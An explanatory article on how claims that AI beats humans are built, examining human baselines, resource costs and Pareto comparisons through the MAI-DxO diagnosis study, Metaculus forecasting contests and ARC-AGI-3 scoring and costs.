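# Comparing AI and human performance on more than one measure

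## What does it mean to say that AI beats humans?

To compare artificial intelligence (AI) with people, researchers give both the same tasks and score them by the same rule. They have done this with board games such as Go, video games such as StarCraft, tests of language and general knowledge and, more recently, medicine and programming. When the AI scores higher, the public usually hears only that AI has beaten humans or that its performance is "superhuman".

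Most of these comparisons use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses "superhuman" for any score above the average accuracy of people on the same questions, so a system can be called superhuman even if many people in the group score higher. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) says that beating people at separate tasks is still the prevailing aim of AI evaluation, and criticizes that aim.

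Some recent claims that AI beats humans are much broader than a test score. In a 2026 paper in the Journal of the American Medical Association, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla surveyed hundreds of studies. They concluded that in the cognitive parts of medicine, AI alone will probably give better care than physicians, even physicians who use AI. *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper* (Landymore, 2026) reports the reply of John Whyte, the association's chief executive. Whyte objected that some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that others contradicted the conclusion, including one in which most patients struggled to get the expertise they needed from a chatbot.

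### One claim and its parts

A claim that AI beats humans has at least five parts: the task, the score, the system, the people and the conditions. A medical example from 2025 shows all five. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* reported that its Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of published hospital cases. That was more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians, and the company said the system also reached the right diagnosis "more cost-effectively". Fortune (2025) repeated the 85% figure and the cost claim, along with the company's claim that the system's clinical reasoning was in many respects better than that of "any individual physician".

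*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the announcement, uses 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The journal selects cases for difficulty and teaching value, and none of the patients is healthy. The doctor or machine reads two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. A separate language model (a program that reads and writes text) holds the case file and gives out a finding only when asked. The choice of cases matters because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and whoever makes the claim usually chooses the set.

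Each diagnosis received two scores. For the first, another language model graded the diagnosis from 1 to 5 using a rubric that physicians had written, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct. The second was the total price of the visits and tests that led to the diagnosis.

MAI-DxO is Microsoft software that directs a language model, which in the headline results is OpenAI's o3. The software has o3 play a panel of five doctors, one of whom ranks the likely diseases while another argues against the leading diagnosis and a third objects to expensive tests. Software that feeds a model information, keeps its notes and carries out its actions is called a harness. A model that works through a task in many steps, using tools or acting on an environment, is called an agent. Running a trained model to get an answer is called inference. Companies usually charge for inference by the token, the unit of text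 that a language model reads and writes, which is often part of a word. Inference cost about 15 cents a case here, which is negligible compared with the cost of the medical tests.

The harness and the budget changed both o3's accuracy and its spending. With a plain prompt, o3 reached 78.6% accuracy and ordered $7,850 of care per case. Inside MAI-DxO with a spending limit, it reached 79.9% for about $2,400. With several panels working in parallel and no limit, it reached 85.5% for $7,184. The physicians averaged 19.9% accuracy and $2,963 per case.

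The 85% accuracy and the lower bill come from two different settings of the system. At its most accurate setting, MAI-DxO's bill per patient was more than twice the physicians'. Microsoft's wording is accurate if one divides the spending by the number of correct diagnoses, which gives about $8,400 for MAI-DxO and $14,900 for the physicians. But a hospital that read the announcement and expected 85% accuracy at a lower cost per patient would be mistaken.

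The study tested 21 physicians from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The best of them got 41% of the cases right. None took the cases as a specialist, so "any individual physician" describes a much broader group than the study tested.

The physicians worked through a text chat and could not use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. The ban was meant to stop them from finding the cases and their answers online, but a working doctor looks things up and asks colleagues. Whether that makes the baseline unfair is a question about human baselines in general. The physicians also saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the headline figures for the AI cover all 304. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so the mismatch does not favor them.

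The full claim is that o3, inside one harness and with $7,184 of care per case, diagnosed 85.5% of 304 hard published cases, while 21 generalist doctors without reference material diagnosed 19.9% of the newest 56 of those cases. This result is impressive, but it is much narrower than "AI beats doctors".

Unlike the cases in the study, most patients in an ordinary clinic have common complaints, and some have nothing wrong with them. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which it is used. Nori and colleagues write that they do not know whether the gains on hard cases carry over to everyday ones. Because the set included no healthy patients, they also could not measure how often the system would find a disease that is not there (a false positive).

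Changing a single part can change the winner. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reported that the model had scored higher than any human candidate ever on the company's two-hour hiring exam for performance engineers, whose job is to make code run faster. A footnote explains that this result combined several tries and selected among them. Hume, in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, gives more detail, having designed the exam. It asks for code that runs in as few clock cycles as possible on a simulated chip, so a lower number is better:

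- In an ordinary session Opus 4.5 got down to 1,790 cycles, about level with the best human result in two hours.
- After two hours in a harness that spends more on inference, it reached 1,579.
- After 11.5 hours in that harness it reached 1,487, and after many hours in an improved one, 1,363.

The fastest human solution, from someone with no time limit, was still substantially better than Claude's best when Hume wrote. So the same model drew with, beat or lost to the best human on the same exam, depending on the harness and the time limit. The human results were not purely human either, since the best two-hour candidate had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model. Hume later moved the exam to puzzles in a tiny, deliberately strange programming language. This was also a distribution shift, but an intended one, and Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle.

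### What a score leaves out

A claim that states all five parts can still omit most of the resources the result required. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018) made this argument about AI progress in general in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, before chatbots were in wide use. They observed that reports of progress mostly plot a score over time, such as points in a game, error rate or accuracy. A field tends to work on what it measures, so if only the score counts, researchers will put too much effort into new records and too little into systems that need less data or computing, or that adapt to other tasks. They wanted to keep benchmarks but measure more, especially the resources that eventual users have to provide.

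*Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI*, a paper revised in 2022, lists eight kinds of resource that an AI system may consume. The examples here come from the 2022 revision.

| Resource | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Examples, measurements, queries | A self-driving car needs live traffic information |
| Knowledge | Rules, constraints and preferences | A spam filter needs to know how bad each kind of mistake is for its user |
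| Software | The main algorithm and everything it runs on | A planning program relies on a separate solver and many libraries |
| Hardware | Computers, sensors, motors, batteries | A drone may need a 3D radar where a camera will not do |
| Manipulation | Human work to assist or oversee the system | Someone has to recalibrate a robot, or watch it |
| Computation | Processor use | A simple classifier compares each new case with every stored one |
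| Network | Communication | A fleet of delivery drones has to stay online |
| Time | Calendar time, including waiting | A digital assistant needs weeks of data to find patterns |

The revision adds two more categories, the size of the model and the energy it uses. The categories overlap. Labelled data, for instance, is both data and human work. Under the revision, overlap is acceptable as long as every resource is included somewhere. Few of these resources appear in a typical headline, and even a study as careful as Microsoft's counts only some of them. Physicians helped to design MAI-DxO, so it drew on expert knowledge, but the cost per case covers only visits and tests.

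Different people bear these burdens at different times. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues divide the life of a system into four stages. Researchers conceive it and pay for failed experiments. A company produces a working version and pays for engineering, hardware and computing. Then someone reproduces it by installing it for users, and perhaps replicates it for a new purpose, such as another language, which takes new data and expertise. Later developers may have to work with awkward code, and society may suffer pollution, lost privacy or the decline of skills that people no longer practise.

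The paper calls the cost of the early stages the system cost, C, and the cost of serving each user or purpose the application cost. For n applications, the total is C + C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ. For example, if a system cost $10 million to develop and $5 to set up for each user, the average cost per user would be $10,005 with 1,000 users and $6 with 10 million. Early speech recognition had high application costs because each user spent hours adapting the program to their own voice. Later systems removed that step.

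Training a physician and developing an AI model both involve large costs before the first patient or user. Nobody can copy a trained physician, so the training cost recurs with each new physician, while a developer can spread the cost of one model over millions of users. Leaving development out of a comparison therefore understates the cost per user of an AI system with few users, but hardly matters for one with very many.

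The comparison also depends on whose burdens are counted. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give the example of automated call centres. The company saves on wages, and its profit may well rise. Callers spend time and patience working through the menus, but the company's accounts don't include this.

### When neither side is simply better

Economists use Pareto dominance to judge whether something has improved without first deciding how much each measure matters. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The options that no other option dominates make up the Pareto surface. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues propose counting a new system as an advance if it expands this surface for some known group of users. A higher score with the same resources qualifies, and so does the same score with less data, computing or human work. By this test the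 call centre was not an advance, because callers were worse off. They would also give credit to a method that falls slightly short of the surface but is more flexible, or very different from the leading approach, in case the leading approach stops improving.

The 2018 paper compares AI systems with each other, but a person can be a point on the same chart. Take three ways of processing insurance claims, with invented numbers:

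| Who processes the claim | Correct decisions | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Human clerk | 90% | $4 |
| AI system A | 95% | $8 |
| AI system B | 88% | $5 |

The clerk dominates system B because the clerk is both more accurate and cheaper. Neither the clerk nor system A dominates the other, since system A is more accurate but costs more, and the table alone can't show which of the two is better.

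Whether the clerk or system A is better depends on the use. If a wrong decision costs the insurer $100, errors add an average of $10 to each claim the clerk handles and $5 to each claim system A handles. That brings the totals to $14 and $13, so system A is the better buy. If a wrong decision costs $20, the totals are $6 and $9, and the clerk is the better buy. The totals are equal when a wrong decision costs $80, and above that system A costs less. The statement "AI is more accurate than clerks" is therefore true but doesn't give the insurer enough information to choose. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues expected this to be the usual situation. They wrote that frequently no technique is "better" than another, and the user has to pick the one that fits.

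Sometimes one side does dominate. Nori and colleagues claim Pareto dominance over physicians for MAI-DxO, and on their two measures they are right: with the spending limit, it was four times as accurate as the physicians and about $570 cheaper per case. But dominance holds only for the measures compared. The study could not count false positives, and MAI-DxO would no longer dominate if it did worse than the physicians on them.

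Anyone who dislikes a result can look for another measure on which their side wins. With enough measures, one side will rarely do at least as well as the other on all of them. The best protection against this is to choose the measures for a stated use before seeing the results.

For most uses, an AI's score should be compared with a sound human baseline and reported with several other measures: how much money each side spends, how long it takes (including checking and redoing work), how much energy it uses, how much data and practice it needs to learn, how well its performance holds up when conditions change, and how often and in what ways it fails.

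## Which people set the human score, and how were they tested?

A human baseline depends on who is tested and under what conditions. The best physician tested on Microsoft's diagnostic cases scored about twice the group's average, and a report could truthfully give either number as the human score. Specialists or several doctors conferring might have done better. Pay can matter because someone who earns a few cents per question has little reason to think hard about a difficult one. Time limits and access to reference material also affect the result.

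The same AI system can look better or worse depending on which people it is compared with. GPT-4's percentile on the American bar exam depended on which test takers made up the comparison group, and the makers of ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games, have changed its human baseline. The right group depends on the claim being tested. The average member of the public is a sensible reference for a claim about everyday reasoning, but not for a claim that AI can replace radiologists.

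### What goes wrong with human baselines

In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew on research in measurement theory and AI evaluation to build a framework for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines. They condensed it into a checklist, which they used to review 115 baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They concluded that current methods are not rigorous enough or documented well enough to measure the difference between people and AI reliably.

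Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, name three faults that reviews have found in comparisons of AI and humans: researchers test few people, or whoever is easy to recruit; they give people and models different questions; and they don't report how uncertain the human score is.

A small human sample is most misleading when the uncertainty in its average isn't reported. Suppose 20 people take a test and average 70%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of that average is 15/√20, or about 3.4 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 77%. A model that scores 75% beats the published average, but another 20 people from the same population might well average higher than the model.

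SuperGLUE and SQuAD were standard tests of language understanding and reading comprehension around 2020, and AI systems beat the human score on both. Tedeschi and colleagues argued in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) that these results did not justify claims of superhuman ability. On several SuperGLUE tasks, the systems answered the whole test while paid online workers answered only a sample of it. SQuAD's human score came from comparing one worker's answer with other workers' answers to the same question, so a worker could lose points for marking a slightly longer or shorter phrase than the others, even if most readers would accept it.

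Readers often can't tell how good a human baseline is because the report omits the test conditions, such as how much time people had. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed the reports for 101 image-understanding benchmarks for AI models. Only 49 had a human baseline, and of those, just one stated a time limit and one the screen resolution.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, would require developers to publish statistics on human performance and state any differences between the human and AI tests. Readers could then give less weight to a poor baseline. A developer without a human baseline would have to explain why and offer another way to interpret the score, such as earlier models' results or expert judgment.

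The answer key can be wrong even when the testing is careful. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave questions from nine existing benchmarks to 117 people recruited online and paid $15 an hour. The questions covered topics such as irony, dark humor, moral permissibility and what other people believe. On average, participants agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. When they judged whether a remark was supportive, they agreed only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing between two options. One such remark was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The key labels it unsupportive, but participants rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average.

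On a test like this, a model that has learned the habits of the people who wrote the answer key could score 90% and look superhuman, even if most people would reject some of its answers. Ying and colleagues chose these benchmarks because the tasks are subjective, so the 69.7% does not apply to arithmetic or programming. They also had people rate each answer on a slider rather than choose one, which may explain some of the disagreement.

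### When the test is unfair to the AI

Most of these faults make people look worse than they are, but unequal conditions can also make AI look worse. Chaz Firestone (2020), whose argument Ying and colleagues take up, applied cognitive science's distinction between performance and competence to comparisons of people and machines. Performance is what someone does on a particular test, while competence is the underlying ability, which the test may fail to bring out. A young child who fails a counting task may be able to count but not to follow the instructions. An image classifier may have to choose one label from a fixed list, while people can say whatever they see. Firestone recommends putting the same limits on people and machines where possible.

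Lampinen (2024) re-examined an earlier finding that language models did worse than people on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. In the earlier research, the people had received instructions and training before the test, and the models had received neither. When Lampinen gave the models a short prompt, with much less in it than the people's training, large models scored higher than the people had. The difference in preparation therefore explained at least part of the apparent gap in grammatical ability.

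The philosopher Cameron Buckner similarly complains that critics tend to compare real machines with idealized people, a habit he calls "anthropofabulation". For example, a critic might conclude that a model does not reason because irrelevant wording changes its answers. Irrelevant wording changes people's answers too, so the finding means little until someone gives the same questions to a human control group.

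If defenders of AI can use these arguments to blame every failure on the test, no result will ever count against the claim of competence. Researchers need to remove the supposed obstacle, as in Lampinen's case, and test again to see whether the score rises. Many users also have no reason to care about competence. If a diagnostic system shows an ability in the laboratory but not under a hospital's own conditions, that ability is of no use to the hospital's patients. Competence matters much more when the ability is dangerous, because someone may later use a better prompt to bring out a skill that a poor test missed, such as designing pathogens.

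Whether it was fair to keep the physicians in Microsoft's study from looking anything up also depends on the claim being made. The ban was reasonable for a claim about what doctors can diagnose from memory. But a claim about replacing doctors in a clinic concerns doctors with their usual resources, and the study did not measure how well they would do on the cases.

### How AI won a forecasting contest without clearly beating the best forecasters

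The human baseline matters even more in forecasting than in most subjects, because a forecaster's accuracy can be judged only against the accuracy of others on the same questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that being right every time is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise.

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting website Metaculus. No AI had won it before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In a separate Metaculus comparison that summer, a team of ten professional forecasters finished very slightly ahead of a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots, by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone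 would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935).

Both results can be true because they have different human baselines. The Cup is open to anyone, and Metaculus advertises it to "forecasters new and experienced". Many entrants answer only a few of the questions, so a bot's rank depends on which entrants it is compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd in the spring 2026 Cup, which was in the top 3% when compared with all 1,130 human entrants. The bot also ranked 33rd against only the 54 people who forecast most often, which is below the middle of that group.

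The professionals in the other comparison, part of a series called FutureEval, are a much stronger group. Metaculus' *FutureEval* page describes them as "hand-picked". They also compete as a team, whereas the Cup ranks each entrant separately. Metaculus combines the team members' forecasts. For a yes-or-no question it takes the median, so one person's bad guess has little effect.

When many bots compete, the winner may be unusually good, unusually lucky or both, so its victory is weak evidence of how well the typical bot performs. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on August 20, shortly before the summer Cup ended, the bot laertes led with 661 points and the best human had 621. Bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, nevertheless compared such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head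 contests.

The choice of bots matters just as much. When Wilson pooled all 274 bots rather than the best ten, they trailed the professionals by 12.08 points per question. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, four of the ten professionals placed above every bot. Depending on who is counted, the same season therefore supports the claim that the best bots match the professionals, that bots are far behind them, or that the top forecasters are still human.

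A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two groups perform equally, so the common description of the FutureEval result as a statistical tie can mislead. In the previous season, spring 2026, the professionals led by 1.25 points on 99 shared questions. The 95% confidence interval ran from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. Metaculus warned readers not to call this a tie, since it had too little data to conclude that the true gap was zero. The professionals clearly won by number of questions, doing better on 64% of them, but the bots tended to win by larger margins, which brought the averages close together.

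The trend is clearer than the current gap. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points a question, well outside the margin of error. By summer 2026, they led by a quarter of a point. Results from elsewhere are consistent with this trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, on the institute's own questions.

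Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that finding. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, says that language models have not matched them in its work for clients, though it admits that its sample is small. It also cites the large leads that Metaculus professionals have held over bots. They did hold such leads in most seasons up to mid-2025, but not in 2026. Its point that Metaculus asks only short-term questions is stronger, because near parity on events a few months away may not extend to events several years away.

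### Comparing AI with the whole human population

Each of these baselines describes one group of people on one set of questions. Romero and colleagues propose replacing them with scales based on the whole world's population. A researcher could then report that a model solves problems that one person in a hundred can solve, rather than that it beat some graduate students on a reasoning test.

The method starts from questions whose human success rates are already known. The questions come from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, a set of public cognitive tests called ICAR, and a two-minute reasoning test that a large British health study gave its participants. A language model then uses written rubrics to rate each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 kinds of demand, such as attention, knowledge and quantitative reasoning.

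Next, a language model estimates what share of the world's population would answer the question correctly. It is given the question, the success rate of the people who were tested on it, and descriptions of those people and of the world's population. It is told to account for differences in age, schooling and language, and for what people forget after leaving school.

The last step turns that share, p, into a level, L:

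L = −log_B(p)

B, the base of the scale, is the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. If B is 10, then 10% of people can answer a level 1 question, 1% can answer a level 2 question, and 0.1% can answer a level 3 question.

The rubrics had assumed a base of 10 for every kind of demand. When Romero and colleagues fitted the bases to their estimates, they got about 5.1 for knowledge and about 32 for volume, which concerns how much material a task involves. About one person in 130 can therefore handle a level 3 knowledge task (5.1³ ≈ 133), but only about one in 33,000 can handle a level 3 volume task (32³ ≈ 32,800). Under the old scale, a model that reached level 3 on both would look equally strong in each, even though far fewer people can reach that level in volume. After the correction, current AI stood higher relative to people in knowledge than in the other abilities.

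The scales could also provide a human reference for the many benchmarks that lack one, because a language model can rate the questions and researchers don't need to recruit new participants.

The results depend heavily on the population estimates, though, because nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues checked their method on a smaller problem by giving language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as the younger participants, and asking for the rate among all participants. On ICAR, the estimates were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for simply assuming that all participants did as well as the subgroup.

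On TIMSS, which covers dozens of countries, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points. They correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup rates, so the adjusted rates seem to have ranked the questions by difficulty less accurately than the unadjusted ones. Romero and colleagues expect better models and more data to close the gap, but they acknowledge that errors grew with cultural distance and that the language models carry Western biases. Going from one subgroup to a sample that includes it is also a much shorter step than going from schoolchildren who took a test in 2009 to all living people.

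Some of the scales don't yet reflect how hard tasks are for people. For comprehension, the fitted base was close to 1, which means success barely fell as rated difficulty rose, so a high level on that scale doesn't mean that few people can do the task. For social understanding, success rose with rated difficulty, probably because there were too few hard questions to fit a line.

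## What happens when one test counts score, experience and money together?

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The score depends on how much of each game a player finishes and how many moves it takes compared with people. ARC Prize also publishes what each AI run costs, so AI and people can be compared on all three measures. By November 2026 the leading AI models finished nearly every game. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, did so in fewer moves than people usually need, but each finished game cost several times as much as paying people to solve it.

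### How a game works

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colors. On each turn the player presses a key, clicks on a square or undoes the last move, and the grid changes. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to find out by experiment which shapes move, what blocks them and what ends the level. The first level is easy, and later levels combine the rules the player has learned. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, which limits how much a player can rely on knowledge from elsewhere.

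The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, treats intelligence as efficiency in learning something new. It measures action efficiency, or how few moves a player needs to solve an unfamiliar game on first contact. Only moves that affect the game count, so a person can stare at the screen for five minutes, or a model can write thousands of words of reasoning, without adding to the total. The count therefore measures how much experience of the game a player needed, but not how much thinking.

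Counting moves also penalizes blind trial and error. In its checks, ARC Prize required that a million random moves not win any level after the first.

### What "100% solvable by humans" means

To see how people play, ARC Prize invited members of the public to a testing center in San Francisco, where 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and each person could try each game only once, for up to 30 minutes. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes. Participants received a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they solved.

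About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished and sent the rest back to their developers. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games is true because ARC Prize chose them this way. It doesn't mean that any one person solved them all. With ten players, a game that only one person in five could solve would have about a 62% chance of passing.

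ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 games that anyone can play online. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l solved it, but only two of 14 solved bp35.

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it contrasted the 100% for people with AI scores below 1%. A forum user, momom2, correctly objected in *momom2's shortform* that the human figure did not show how many people solved each game or what they scored on average. The 100% is the share of games that at least two people finished, while an AI's score also depends on its moves. OpenAI later estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the AI's scale. The gap in March was still very large, but about half as wide as the launch figures suggested.

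### How the scoring works

For each level, ARC Prize compares the number of moves the AI made with the median number among people who finished that level. If the number of people is even, it uses the higher of the two middle counts. Because this excludes people who didn't finish, the baseline describes a typical successful player rather than a typical person.

The basic score for a level is:

S = (h / a)²

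Here h is the human baseline and a is the number of moves the AI made. If people need 10 moves and the AI needs 100, the AI scores (10/100)² = 1%. With 20 moves it scores 25%, and with 10 it scores 100%. ARC Prize squares the ratio because it considered half credit too generous for an AI that takes twice as many moves as people.

An AI that needs fewer moves than people can score above 100% on a level, up to a cap. The paper's formula limits the ratio h/a to 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow a score of 132%. But the paper's text gives a maximum of 115%, and so does ARC Prize's scoring documentation. The intended formula therefore seems to be:

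S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

The score for a game is an average in which later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last and add up to 15. The game score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI finished, so an AI that finishes only the first four gets at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The total score is the average over all games.

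Extra credit on one level can make up for a poor result on another, and how much depends on where the formula applies the cap. Suppose an AI reaches the cap on the first four levels and takes twice the human number of moves on the fifth. It scores (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.25)/15 = 85%. The formula printed in the paper would give the same play 96.5%. Under either rule, an AI can reach 100% while doing worse than people on some levels, although ARC Prize has described a perfect score as meaning that the AI matches people on every level.

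Until April 2026, ARC Prize used a stricter human baseline, comparing AI with the second-best person on each level, and capped level scores at 100%. It switched to the median because one person's lucky early choice could set a standard that good reasoning alone could not meet. It estimated that the changes raised scores by half a percentage point, far too little to explain the later results.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

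ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 unpublished games, which it calls the semi-private set. The best model at launch scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found no progress in the next models tested, but its *Results* shows that scores rose quickly from July.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
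| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Only a few leading models have scored near 100%, and many others still do badly. Grok 4.7 scored 10% in September, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4% in October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6% in November.

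Better models produced only part of the increase. The harness also changed, and it has a very large effect on scores in these games. ARC Prize's standard harness is deliberately simple and treats all companies' models alike. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems that this harness caused for GPT-5.6 Sol, the version of GPT-5.6 behind the July score. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again on the next turn from only a record of its moves and some short notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

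OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with "compaction", which summarizes the model's history when it gets too long. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two models played different sets of games.

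ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways, and reported the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The provider's harness keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. Three of the six settings show the pattern:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
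| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Astra scored far higher in the provider's harness with reasoning set to "none" than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The provider's harness was also cheaper. Across the games and settings that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the provider's. More reasoning often lowered the cost too, probably because a model that has worked out the game makes fewer moves and so needs fewer calls to OpenAI's computers. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so small differences among scores near 100% mean little.

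The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol mixes two harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The provider's harness then raised Astra's score to 99.9%. Most of the increase therefore came from the change of model.

Whether the provider's harness is fair depends on what it adds. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, told critics that general settings available to every customer are acceptable, but software made for the benchmark is not. He accepts that settings will differ between companies, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. His position seems reasonable, because people remember what they were thinking on the previous turn, and keeping its reasoning gives a model no special knowledge of the games.

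A harness made for the games can raise scores much more. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, described software that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached about 99% on the public games this way, without any change to the models. The researchers reran low-scoring games with the stronger model and kept the better result.

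Success on public games may not carry over to new ones. In ARC Prize's tests, a harness that Duke University researchers had built around three games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. Such results partly measure the skill of the people who built the harness.

### Astra needed fewer moves than people

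Before the launch, ARC Prize thought an AI might learn to finish the games but would have to explore much more than a person, so it expected move counts to keep separating the two. Early results fit this expectation. The two best entries in a 2025 preview contest searched through as many moves as they could in the hope of finding a winning combination, and the better one scored 12.58%.

Astra proved the expectation wrong. At maximum effort in the provider's harness, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as closer to all or nothing, meaning that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Most of Astra's lead doesn't show in the benchmark score, which is capped at 115% per level. An AI gets that score whether it uses 10% or 50% fewer moves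 than the human baseline.

In its notes, Astra reduced each game to its own shorthand, with the position of every object and the planned order of moves. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate test with a harness that let Astra run programs, it wrote a maze solver for one game and then added tools to fight guards and predict patrols. The people in the study had neither a computer program nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats that test as a result for the model and its tools together.

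The comparison of moves has limits even without such tools. ARC Prize paid people for solving games, regardless of how many moves they took, and they were under time pressure, so clicking on something to see what it did was a sensible way to save time. With a bonus for each move saved, they might have played more carefully and narrowed the gap. The count also omits whatever a player learned before the first move, including what the model learned from its training data.

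### What a solved game costs

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid people $115 a session, and they tried about nine games each, which comes to $12.78 per game attempted. By that comparison Astra was 27 times as expensive.

People failed more than half of the time, while Astra finished nearly everything. At the 42% success rate on the public games, one solution takes about 2.4 human attempts. Those attempts cost about $30, plus a $5 bonus for solving the game.

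| | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per game attempted | $342 | $12.78 |
| Share of games solved | Nearly all | 42% |
| Cost per game solved | About $342 | About $35 |

Astra costs 27 times as much as humans, or about ten times as much when failures are counted. Even for bp35, which only two of 14 people solved, each human solution would cost about $94 at the same rates.

The $35 figure is rough. The fee is $115 in ARC Prize's post about Astra, about $130 in its post about the human study, and $115 to $140 in the paper. The number of games per session is also uncertain, since 2,893 recorded attempts by 486 people average only about six each. With six attempts and a fee of $140, a solved game would cost about $60, and Astra would be nearly six times as expensive.

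People's success rate might also differ on the games Astra played. The paper describes the public games as easier than the unpublished ones, which would make the true human cost higher. But ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set. People would have to solve fewer than one in 20 of the semi-private games for their cost per solution to approach Astra's.

Astra finishes more games in fewer moves, but people cost less, so which is better depends on what a move costs. Suppose Astra saves 200 moves per solved game, an invented figure. Its extra cost of about $307 is then worth paying only if each move costs more than about $1.50. A move costs nothing in a puzzle game, but if each move were a laboratory experiment, Astra could easily be the better buy.

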